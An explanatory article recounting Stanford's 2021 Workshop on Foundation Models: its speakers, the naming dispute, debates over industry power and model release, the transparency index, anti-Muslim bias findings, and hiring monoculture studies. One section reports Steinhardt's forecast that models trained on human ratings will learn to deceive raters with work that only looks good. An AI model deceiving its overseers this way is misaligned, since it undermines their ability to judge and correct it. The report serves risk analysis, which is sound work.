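# Stanford's 2021 Workshop on Foundation Models

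## What was the workshop, and what led Stanford to hold it?

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) held the Workshop on Foundation Models online on 23 and 24 August 2021. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) had announced the centre five days earlier. Researchers from universities and companies discussed how large, general-purpose AI models work, who can afford to make them, what they are good for and whom they might harm. Stanford researchers had introduced the term "foundation model" in a long report a week before the workshop, and some of the sharpest arguments at the time were about the name.

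### Training once, adapting many times

For most of the history of machine learning, a team that wanted a computer to sort reviews or answer questions collected labelled examples of that one task and trained a model on them. The workshop discussed a method that starts with a more general stage, in which developers train a model on a huge body of text without human labels. BERT, a Google model from 2018, was trained to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on either side. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict what comes next. In both cases the text contains the right answer, so the training program can check each prediction and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Researchers call this self-supervision.

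The second stage is adaptation, which fits the trained model to a particular job. With BERT, developers usually continue the training on a small set of labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. With GPT-3, a user can often skip further training and type an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples. Adaptation is much cheaper than the first stage and happens far more often. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford doctoral student who helped lead the writing of the report, discussed BERT in the CS224U Podcast's *Podcast episode: Rishi Bommasani* (2022), recorded for a Stanford course on language understanding. He said Google had trained BERT once, and estimated that researchers had since fine-tuned it at least tens of thousands of times.

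*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. The workshop invitation, on Stanford HAI's page *Workshop on Foundation Models* (2021), words this slightly differently, describing a single model trained on "raw data", potentially of several kinds, such as text and images, that people can usefully adapt to many tasks. "Broad" describes the range of the data and "raw" its condition, so an enormous collection of hand-labelled pictures might count as broad data but not as raw data. "Raw" is also slightly inaccurate because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, even the most permissive crawl of the internet needs some selection and filtering.

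Neither wording sets a minimum size. BERT qualifies, as does GPT-3, which has some 500 times as many parameters. Models of images, code or proteins also qualify, though large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text, were the most prominent kind in 2021. Bommasani later told the CS224U Podcast that a change in how researchers worked perhaps captured the idea better than a technical definition did. He said researchers now treated one general model as infrastructure and asked what they could adapt it to do.

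Bommasani and colleagues use two terms to explain why this matters. *Emergence* means that a system's behaviour arises from its training without anyone explicitly building it in. GPT-3's developers trained it only to predict text, yet it can learn a new task from a few examples in its input, an ability known as in-context learning. *Homogenization* means that many applications rely on the same few methods or models. In their account, both have grown in steps. In early machine learning, the procedure for a task emerged from examples, and one learning algorithm served many applications. With deep learning, the features used to make predictions also emerged, and applications shared a network architecture. With foundation models, whole abilities emerge, and applications share the model itself.

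Fixing the shared model can improve every product that developers build on it, but any defect in the model also passes to all of those products. If a defect emerged in training, the developers may not know it is there.

### From Mistral to a research centre

The centre grew out of an attempt to copy GPT-3. In the winter of 2020–21, Chris Ré, a Stanford computer scientist, proposed building such a model at the university and recruited his colleague Percy Liang. In the CS224U Podcast's *Podcast episode: Percy Liang* (2022), Liang remembered the idea as an almost whimsical thought experiment. He had been sceptical of such models, having worked on more formal approaches to language and on ways to make systems fail. GPT-3's generality changed his mind, and he said he "would not have started a center based on BERT."

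The project was called Mistral. The team planned to reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, as a warm-up, and nobody expected trouble. GPT-2's versions range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. As Bommasani told the CS224U Podcast, the warm-up took six or seven months, and in April 2022 the team was still working on the largest version.

The difficulty lay in details that published papers left out. At the smallest size, the team trained one model after another from different random starting points, and all of them looked equally good. At the next size, 355 million parameters, the values inside the network grew out of control in some runs and performance collapsed. The small models would have failed the same way if the team had trained them longer. One important fix was to do a single multiplication inside the network at full numerical precision while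 leaving the rest at half precision. The team tracked the problem down by comparing its code with code published by EleutherAI, an online collective. Bommasani said other groups training large models had their own fixes but for some reason did not put them in their papers.

So even capable engineers at the university who understood the theory could not readily repeat what a company had done. Bommasani and colleagues described this as a general problem. Industry had built nearly all the foundation models, OpenAI had not released GPT-3 for download, and most researchers could not afford to train one. Academics could study smaller models and extrapolate when larger ones differed only in degree, but not for abilities such as in-context learning, which researchers had seen only in models above a certain size.

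Meanwhile, the Mistral group found that people across the university were interested in these models for very different reasons. An informal community formed in March 2021, at first little more than a mailing list. Liang talked to people that spring and concluded, as he told the CS224U Podcast, that copying GPT-3 "isn't really the full story". A university had lawyers, doctors, economists and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and it had no product to sell. He also conceded in that interview that the university was not fully separate from industry, since students leave for jobs at the companies and faculty have friends there.

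The report also began loosely, as a set of "one-pagers". Liang asked each group to write one on its own area, partly so that the members could find out what the others thought and where they misunderstood one another. Every group wrote more than a page, and over the summer the one-pagers grew into chapters, which Bommasani worked to connect. Bommasani and colleagues published the report on 16 August 2021. Two days later, Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) announced the centre, with Liang as director. HAI said that the initiative included more than 175 researchers from at least ten departments, and that the report was 200 pages long and written by "more than 100 scholars".

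Bommasani and colleagues' original web page lists 114 authors for the report. The revised text of July 2022 lists 112, leaving out Dan Jurafsky and Isabelle Levent. The report has 26 sections in four parts: six on capabilities such as language and robotics, three on applications (healthcare, law and education), eleven on the technology and six on society. A separate group wrote each section, and according to the report, not every author holds all of the views in it.

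Much of the report surveys existing research. Its timing was unusual, since scholars more often describe a change of method after it is complete. According to HAI, the workshop was meant to complement the report by opening the discussion to people outside Stanford. Some of them had already commented. The report's acknowledgements thank some forty readers for feedback, including four who later sat on the workshop's panels: Jack Clark, Su Lin Blodgett, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Kreps. Still, by the time the public discussion began, Stanford had already set up the centre, written the report and chosen the name "foundation models".

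### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

Others had been arguing about the same models for months, and two of them had lost their jobs. In March 2021, the month Stanford's informal community formed, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models could be too big. Their table of recent models runs from BERT, with 340 million parameters, to Google's Switch-C, with about 1.6 trillion. They doubted that anyone had thought hard enough about the downsides of that growth.

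One concern was environmental. Training uses a great deal of energy, and the people whom climate change hits first are seldom those whom English-language models serve. They also argued that a larger sample of the internet is not a fairer one, because access to the internet is unequal and because the crawling and filtering of pages favour dominant views at each step. They warned of "documentation debt", where a dataset has grown too large for anyone to know what is in it, and advised developers to collect only as much data as they could document. Finally, they held that language models manipulate the form of language without understanding it. Readers supply the meaning themselves, so they may mistake fluent text, including any prejudice the model has absorbed, for something that somebody meant.

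Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020, before the paper appeared. According to Fortune (2021), Gebru said that Google fired her after she questioned its treatment of Black employees, amid a dispute with managers over publishing a research paper on the ethics of such systems. Google insisted that she had resigned. On 19 February 2021, Google dismissed the team's other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, stating that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and removed confidential documents and other employees' private data. A source told Axios, in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), that Mitchell had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination and harassment, which may have been the same conduct Google described.

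Mitchell had also worked on the paper. Its fourth author appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender (2022) names Mitchell among her collaborators in slides for *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

The Stanford report cites this work on the first page of its introduction as evidence that the models were under intense scrutiny, but the reception was still contentious. Emerging Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) traced the dispute at the event to Gebru's dismissal, and some critics saw the new name as a way of leaving that history behind. Christopher Potts, who led the writing of the report's philosophy section and interviewed both Bommasani and Liang, told the CS224U Podcast that he had thought of the Stanford group as a counterweight to the large technology companies. He found that people on Twitter lumped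 Stanford together with those companies.

### The programme and the recordings

Liang and Bommasani organised the event as two half-days, each from 9.30 a.m. to 2.30 p.m. Pacific time. Fei-Fei Li, HAI's co-director, opened the first day with a five-minute introduction, and Liang then explained the idea of a foundation model. Four sessions followed, two a day. According to the programme (Stanford CRFM, 2021), each session had a half-hour keynote, two or three ten-minute talks, questions and an hour-long panel.

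| Session | Keynote | Short talks | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Opportunities and Responsibility (23 August) | Jack Clark (Anthropic) | Michael Bernstein; Dan Ho | Clark, Su Lin Blodgett (Microsoft), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Joelle Pineau (Facebook, McGill), Jacob Steinhardt (Berkeley); moderator Percy Liang |
| II. Technological Foundations (23 August) | Yejin Choi (University of Washington, Allen Institute for AI) | Chelsea Finn; Tengyu Ma; Tatsu Hashimoto | Choi, Sanjeev Arora (Princeton), Kavita Bala (Cornell), Jitendra Malik (Berkeley), Natalie Schluter (Google Brain, IT University of Copenhagen); moderator Chris Manning |
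| III. Industry and Applications (24 August) | Slav Petrov (Google) | Erik Brynjolfsson; Matei Zaharia; Siddharth Karamcheti and Laurel Orr | Petrov, Michael Carbin (MIT), Pascale Fung (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology), Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI), Jakob Uszkoreit (Inceptive), Thomas Wolf (Hugging Face); moderator Chris Ré |
| IV. Harms and Society (24 August) | Margaret Mitchell (Hugging Face) | James Zou; Shelby Grossman; Katie Creel | Mitchell, Angèle Christin (Stanford), Sarah Kreps (Cornell), Sameer Singh (UC Irvine); moderator Rob Reich |

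All four keynote speakers came from outside Stanford. Everyone who gave a short talk worked or studied at the university, and all but Zou had helped write the report. Karamcheti and Orr, who spoke on infrastructure for training language models, had led the work on Mistral. Of the four people who signed the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, only Mitchell was on the programme. She gave her keynote, on inequity in AI, six months after Google had dismissed her. Petrov, a senior research director at Google, spoke the same day.

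The invitation set out ten questions. Several concerned harm and power: how to deal with inequitable effects, who is responsible when an application hurts someone, and what to do about the concentration of control. Others concerned data, evaluation, and how to do sound science on models too costly for thorough experiments. Critics noticed that none of the ten was about whether developers should build such models at all.

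The workshop page on Stanford CRFM's website has recordings of the welcome and each session, and HAI's event page links to them. Written accounts are less complete. The programme gives titles and times but no abstracts. Rylan Schaeffer, an attendee who says he "casually listened in", posted a few sentences on each of the talks by Bernstein, Ho and Petrov soon after the event, in *Stanford's Workshop on Foundation Models* (Schaeffer, 2021). The Emerging Tech Brew article of 30 August covers the argument around the workshop more than the talks.

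In October, the organisers published their own retrospective, *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021). They mostly answer critics of the report, but also recall stressing at the workshop that diversity of people, institutions and disciplines was necessary, though not sufficient, for development to put people first. They thank seven scholars, three of whom (Blodgett, Malik and Steinhardt) had been panellists, for extended written responses to the report. CRFM collected these responses on a separate page, *Commentaries Responding to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"* (Stanford CRFM, 2021).

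## Who did speakers think should build and govern these models?

Jack Clark gave the first keynote, "What Has Happened, Where Are We Going, and Who Gets to Build Them". In his newsletter that day, *Import AI 263* (23 August), he said the talk would concentrate on the centralisation of resources and power. He saw foundation models mostly as a sign that AI was becoming an industry. An organisation gets such a model, he wrote, once it has built systems that can put computing, data, training time and engineers' time into it. Some people disliked the models because of how they interacted with existing power structures. To address the imbalance, Clark proposed to "try to increase the number of actors that can work on them".

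Clark was becoming one of those actors himself. He had been policy director at OpenAI, according to his biography on an OECD events site, and had just co-founded Anthropic. "More actors" could mean a few more companies with rich investors or thousands of academics, and the two would distribute power quite differently. The extra companies did come, and in 2025 Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* called startups like OpenAI and Anthropic the most valuable private companies in history.

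The workshop's organisers also wanted academics involved. Bommasani and Liang wrote that the cost of training kept most researchers from directly shaping the models, and they wanted big technology companies to have less power over the models. In the Stanford report, Bommasani and colleagues had suggested public investment like that behind the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. They also mentioned volunteer computing, in which people lend spare capacity on their own computers.

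### Research without the largest budgets

Stanford CRFM's programme gives only the title of Yejin Choi's keynote, "David V.S. Goliath", and a subtitle about the art of leaderboarding when models are extremely large. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a test. Slav Petrov of Google asked in his keynote "Is Scale All We Need?", and Schaeffer recorded the answer.

Petrov said that a model includes its training data, training settings and loss function (the formula that scores its errors) as well as its architecture. The full model is often too big to use in practice, so engineers distil it by training a smaller model to imitate it, or they compute answers in advance and store them. Petrov argued that scaling would not provide the right means of controlling the system, justifications for its decisions, or realistic expectations among its users, since none of these problems depends on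 scale.

Petrov's employer could afford to work at a larger scale than almost anyone, which gives his argument some weight. If he was right, a university lab could work on those problems too. Bommasani made a related point on the CS224U Podcast the following April, saying that only a few questions in language research require training a massive model. Christopher Potts added that ten years earlier he would have asked a student with a new idea for about 10,000 training examples. Now, he said, the student might need only a hundred test examples, or ideally a thousand, and no training data.

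But some abilities had appeared only in very large models, and a lab that wants to study them must train such a model or get access to someone else's. Siddharth Karamcheti and Laurel Orr, who led Mistral, gave a talk titled "Towards Transparent Foundations". Bommasani recalled that Hugging Face's popular software was good for fine-tuning, but nobody had tested it for training a model from scratch, even at a thousandth of GPT-3's size.

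Open code helps newcomers because much of the knowledge needed to train large models is informal. According to Bommasani, roughly every tenfold increase in size brings a new problem. When Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM crashed in training, the engineers went back to a saved copy from before the crash, changed the order of the data and continued. Bommasani knew of nobody who could train a model of that size without this trick. In April 2022, the largest model built outside the big companies was EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. BigScience, a project led by Hugging Face, was still training one with 176 billion.

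### Lower barriers to using a model

Using a model is much cheaper than building one. According to Schaeffer's summary, Michael Bernstein said in his talk, "Threshold Effects", that a lower barrier to entry leads to widespread adoption, often with uses that nobody intended. Clark's newsletter reported that after EleutherAI released a six-billion-parameter model, an online collective fine-tuned it on *My Little Pony* fan fiction. Clark took this as a sign of an era of "DIY AI", with uses that would range from the banal to the dangerous.

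According to Schaeffer, Dan Ho saw a similar opportunity for easy gains in making the law accessible to everyone, although the models did not always reason well about legal questions. This is a problem because people who cannot afford a lawyer are also poorly placed to spot a wrong answer.

In his note on Bernstein's talk, Schaeffer also writes that "perhaps in 5 years" everyone would have a personal GPT-3 to manage their email, their Twitter accounts and their "secret troll accounts". He does not say whether the idea was Bernstein's or his own.

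OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, so it would still have controlled the model even if everyone had used a personal GPT-3.

### Universities and their ties to industry

GPT-3 reportedly cost $12 million to train, according to Emerging Tech Brew. A university that wanted to work at that scale would need a great deal of computing. Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of the AI Now Institute, warned on Twitter that expanding access to computing could also increase the power of the few companies that control it. If those companies provide computing through grants or discounts, more researchers can do the work, but more of them also depend on firms they may need to criticise.

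Stella Biderman, the lead researcher at EleutherAI, told Emerging Tech Brew that people had already seen where industry control of research leads, citing doctors who endorsed cigarettes in the 1950s and energy companies that suppressed information about climate change in the 1980s. She did not oppose building large models, since her own group was building them. Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", doubted that outsiders had much influence, and asked on Twitter whether industry would listen if academia and government said "don't".

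Bommasani and Potts discussed the complaint on the CS224U Podcast in April 2022, without naming Whittaker or Biderman. Potts had seen Stanford as a counterweight to the technology companies, and said its funding was tiny compared with theirs. Bommasani said the report was not really a product of any funding, and agreed that the group could have made this clear. He also accepted that Stanford might in many ways be closer to Google than to a poorer university, and that some people had worked at both Stanford and Google. Potts acknowledged ties through money and the jobs that students take, and said the best he could do was to act as someone unencumbered by them.

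That is a reasonable defence of the report, whose sections on society are quite critical of the models. It is a weaker answer to Whittaker, because scholars who write one paper without company money may still need a company's computers or permission for the next.

### Who decides on release?

The workshop's panellists included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Joelle Pineau of Facebook, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. A company that builds a model also decides who else may examine it, and their employers made this decision very differently. The programme does not give the panellists' arguments, but Liang, Bommasani and colleagues described the companies' policies nine months later in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*.

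Meta (formerly Facebook) and Hugging Face's BigScience project favoured broadly open release. OpenAI wanted to release models in stages and offered the public only an API, which let people send requests to a model on the company's servers. Microsoft gave API access to selected academics. Google had released only a paper about its largest model.

Girish Sastry argued in a 2021 commentary on the Stanford report that release is not a yes-or-no choice and that there might be "a vast and underexplored design space" of options. Liang and colleagues later organised that space around four questions.

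- **What?** A developer can release the model itself, or the means to build one: a paper, code, data or computing. With an API, the developer can monitor users and cut them off. Handing over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, allows deeper research but usually gives up that control. Even a paper counts as a release, because a detailed one may let a rich group copy the model.
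- **To whom?** Access can begin with trusted colleagues, then extend to researchers who apply, then to the public.
- **When?** Each wider stage should wait until conditions are met, such as a safety standard and enough time for analysis.
- **How?** Developers should maintain a released model as they maintain software, with a way for users to report faults and a duty to announce changes.

They also proposed a review board. A developer would announce which models were available, and a researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal stating the access needed and the ethical risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess the proposal, and the board would then make a recommendation. Norms would develop from many of these case-by-case decisions. Bernstein, Biderman, Clark, Ho and Horvitz, who were on several sides of the argument, gave feedback on the plan for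 the board.

The plan's weak point was its last step, where the developer could overrule the board. Liang and colleagues accepted this because a board without developers might achieve little, while one dominated by them would not deserve public trust. They hoped that making refusals public would put enough pressure on developers. The plan also did not fully solve the problem Whittaker had raised, since it called for developers to give researchers cloud credits, among other things.

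In February 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reported that there was still no standards body to form a consensus on responsible release. Members of the US Congress soon asked Meta to explain why it had released the weights of its LLaMA model, which they considered dangerous, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford and Princeton held a workshop on open models that year, with Pineau, by then Meta's vice-president of AI research, as keynote speaker. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues announced it in *Is the future of AI open or closed?*, which warned that closed models could concentrate power to a degree "never before seen in the history of capitalism", but that bad actors might find open ones easier to misuse.

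### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

CRFM had more success with a method that needed no company's permission. Since 2023 its researchers and colleagues elsewhere have compiled an index that scores developers on how much they disclose. Both of the workshop's organisers work on the index, and Ho sits on its advisory board. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern the making of a model, such as the sources of its data and the energy used in training. Thirty concern the model itself, including its risks and how the developer tested them. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, including the five largest government contracts for its use. The researchers send companies their scores and let them contest them.

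| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Main source of information | Public documents | Companies' own reports | Companies' reports for seven; researchers' searches for six |

The mean score fell sharply in 2025, but the three years are not strictly comparable. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies for reports, in which they disclosed facts for the first time. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 mean would be about 49 and the drop would be roughly half as large.

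Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the best scorers, disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to compile the information themselves for some companies, including Anthropic, Clark's company.

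IBM scored 95 points, so disclosure seems possible for a company that wants it. Only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. Companies that release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose how they made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, yet they averaged only 30 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend heavily on the effort a company puts into its report, so a low score can reflect indifference to the index as well as secrecy.

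The index had its own ties to industry. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed this and said that they had finalized the scores beforehand and that Bommasani had independently reviewed Klyman's work.

By then, legislators were starting to require some of what developers had been asked to disclose voluntarily for the index. California and the European Union had passed laws requiring transparency about the risks of the most advanced models. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with publishing fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. Some of those frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who has the authority to decide.

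## What harms did speakers warn of, and were they right?

Margaret Mitchell gave the keynote of the workshop's last session, on harms and society. She said that when Stanford first invited her, her "gut reaction was to decline". The organisers had also invited Gebru, Bender and many other critics of large language models, all of whom declined. Mitchell came because she respected many of the researchers at HAI.

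In her talk, "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI", she used her hosts as an example. She scrolled through HAI's roster and remarked on how homogeneous the faculty had been when the institute began, even with Fei-Fei Li as co-director. She accepted that nobody had meant to exclude anyone, but argued that people who don't deliberately examine their own biases "implicitly propagate the message that some people are more welcome than others". She thought the Stanford report and the workshop had been more inclusive.

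Mitchell believed that dealing with the models' social harms would take a diverse community of engineers. She also questioned what Stanford might give up in return for access to technology companies' computers. She thought the models should serve as support structures, with people as the foundation.

A faculty roster is evidence about an institute, but only weak evidence about how any model behaves. Still, a narrow group of researchers may not think to look for some harms. The next talk was about a harm that had received relatively little attention.

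### Anti-Muslim bias

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, spoke about anti-Muslim bias in language models. Most earlier research on bias in these models had concerned race and gender. In January 2021, Abid, Farooqi and Zou reported several tests of GPT-3 in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*. In one, they had the model continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained violent words or phrases. The rate for Jews, Christians, Buddhists and other groups was 5–15%, according to *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026).

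The violent continuations varied in their weapons and settings, so GPT-3 was not just repeating a few headlines it had memorised. It still wrote violent continuations when the prompt said that the two Muslims had walked into a mosque to worship peacefully. When Abid and colleagues asked the model to complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", it answered "terrorist" 23% of the time, and for "Jewish" it answered "money" 5% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 to turn short descriptions of photographs into longer stories, and some stories became violent when the description mentioned a headscarf.

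The counting method was crude. A continuation counted as violent if it contained any listed word, even as part of another word. The list included "shot" and "ax", so a mention of "shots of vodka" or "tax" would count. But the same rule applied to every religion, so it is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Abid and colleagues tried to reduce the violence by putting a compliment before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Across 50 positive adjectives, the average rate of violent completions fell from 66% to 46%. The six best adjectives brought it down to 20%, still above the 13–15% for Christians. "Calm" made no significant difference. "Luxurious" worked well because it shifted the model's writing to subjects such as expensive restaurants, although in one example the two Muslims robbed a bank. Abid and colleagues acknowledged that this was not a general solution.

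OpenAI's remedy was to fine-tune GPT-3 to reduce biased and toxic output. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) repeated the test on the fine-tuned model in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* and found few violent continuations and only a very weak bias. But when they replaced the names of the religions with common first names associated with them, violent continuations became more common again, and more so for Muslim names. A follow-up, *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023), called the success of the tuning "shallow" and found that even this improvement was much weaker in ChatGPT.

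By 2026, researchers were looking for subtler differences. Israelsen and colleagues tested 20 recent models with a simulated user who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The 14 religions or non-religious positions gave 182 possible conversions, and each model responded to all of them, for a total of 3,640 answers. GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement). Its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample of 28 answers.

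Every model treated some conversions differently from their reverse. On average, the models encouraged people to become Catholic and discouraged them from becoming Jehovah's Witnesses. They supported joining Sunni and Shiite Islam about as much as leaving. The average for Buddhism was also about even, but only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20 and several others strongly disfavoured it.

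Israelsen and colleagues did not call these differences bias, since religions differ in how they receive converts and what they demand of them. Their test also does not measure how often a current model would link Muslims with violence if someone repeated the 2021 experiment. Zou's warning was clearly right about GPT-3, and the problem outlasted the first attempts to fix it, but there is no comparable figure for the models of 2026.

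### Disinformation

The workshop's invitation listed widespread disinformation as one of the models' clear risks. Shelby Grossman of the Stanford Internet Observatory discussed this risk in a talk titled "How Foundation Models will Shape Disinformation, and Implications for Human Detection".

Later research gives some reason for concern. Israelsen and colleagues reviewed it and report that text from language models can change people's views, although it is unclear for how long, and that people tend to overestimate how accurate such text is. Several studies traced part of the persuasive effect to facts, numbers and other material that seems objective. If so, readers who watch only for angry or emotional propaganda may miss the more effective kind. But these findings cover only the text's effect on people who read it, and propaganda also has to reach people to succeed.

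### Shared models and repeated rejection

The philosopher Katie Creel gave the last short talk, "Homogenization and the Ethics of Scale". She warned that reusing one model in many places can hurt people even if the model is no worse than what it replaces. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five reject the applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use one model that makes the same error each time, the probability is 20%.

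| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful rejections per applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all five employers reject her | 0.03% | 20% |
| Chance that none of them does | 33% | 80% |

Of 10,000 qualified applicants, about three would be rejected by every employer if the employers' errors were independent, compared with 2,000 if they all used the shared model. No employer could detect the difference from its own records, because its error rate would be 20% in both cases.

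In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Creel, Bommasani, Liang and two colleagues made this idea testable by predicting that when systems share components, more people will get bad results from all of them. Four of the five also worked on *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which studied 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics.

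Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics did not recommend anyone who scored below 0.5. Employers typically rejected those people without looking at their applications. Applicants could not replay the games for 330 days, so one poor performance could also hurt their applications to other employers.

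Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% received no recommendation. Of those who applied for ten, 4% received none. The average rejection rate was about 42%, so independent decisions would have produced very roughly 3% and 0.02%. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten jobs, so the 4% is about 20 people. But the excess appeared at every number of applications, and chance cannot plausibly explain it.

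For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company turned down was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. They concluded that the excess of such rejections might be distinctive to having one provider assess everyone.

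This comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier researchers designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak candidate will tend to fail everywhere even if every employer judges independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' quality, which they acknowledge affects the finding. They measured repeated rejection rather than the repeated error described in the five-employer example.

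They could, however, test whether any applicant was rejected by every model. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least favoured applicant received 52 recommendations. The difficulty was finding the right jobs. If people applied only to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them to below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

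*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes a philosophical objection. Suppose several firms use the same ranking and hire one after another, each taking the best candidate left. The first firm hires the top candidate, so the second has to move down the list, and rejection by the first firm therefore does not mean rejection by all of them. This is a good reply where firms rank people for a fixed number of places, but it is less convincing for a cut-off like the one pymetrics used, because an applicant who scores 0.49 still fails it however many stronger candidates are hired elsewhere.

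The hiring data are also relevant to Mitchell's point about unintended exclusion. Under a common American guideline, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. The pymetrics models passed this test overall, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. But when each job was assessed separately, about 11% of the positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, and its games did not overtly involve race. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased.

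The pymetrics models were small classifiers trained on game results, not foundation models, so the study tests the general idea more than the technology the workshop discussed. But Bommasani, Bana and colleagues point out in *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* that new hiring tools use language models and agents. An employer that changes vendors to get a second opinion might then get the same underlying model.

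### Steinhardt's forecast

Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, who had been on the first day's panel, was more worried about behaviour the models did not yet show. He liked the Stanford report and thought its two themes, emergence and homogenization, were the right ones, but that it stopped short of their logical conclusions. He tried to draw those conclusions that October in a commentary, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*.

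Steinhardt used "emergence" to mean a change in kind that results from a change in amount, as when a slight rise in temperature melts ice. He noted that GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic had emerged from only a thirtyfold increase in model size. He expected more such abilities to emerge, some quite suddenly, and gave hacking as an example of one that people could misuse before anyone had time to respond.

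Steinhardt also expected models to become deceptive as they got better at planning and more aware of their situation. Developers were increasingly training models on human ratings. A rater who cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good will reward both equally, and the second may be easier to produce. He thought this would increase the incentive to deceive, and that more capable models would be better able to do so.

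Homogenization would slow the response to harms, because the enormous datasets behind a shared model are hard to replace. Steinhardt pointed out that even known stereotypes had not been fixed. He estimated that a new ability took between six months and five years to become ubiquitous, while institutions often needed years or decades to react. He compared the task to repairing a rocket during take-off and wanted people to start earlier, by thinking a decade ahead.

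The history of anti-Muslim bias supports him only in part. OpenAI greatly reduced the most obvious symptom within about a year and a half of the study by Zou and his colleagues, without replacing the original training data, but the underlying association was slower to disappear.

### Are sudden abilities real?

Rylan Schaeffer, who took notes on several of the workshop's talks, later challenged the premise that models gain abilities suddenly. In 2023, he and two Stanford colleagues argued that many apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). Of the 29 metrics they examined, 25 showed no sudden change, and Schaeffer called the other four "very harsh judges".

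One harsh metric is exact match, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit sum and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, so that it gets the whole sum right with probability *p*⁵. When *p* rises from 50% to 60%, the exact-match score rises from 3% to 8%, but when *p* rises from 80% to 90%, the score rises from 33% to 59%. The model's accuracy on each digit improves by the same amount both times, but a graph of its exact-match scores would suggest that it had suddenly learned to add. Schaeffer's group also produced the effect on purpose by applying harsh metrics to a vision model, although nobody had claimed that large vision models had emergent abilities.

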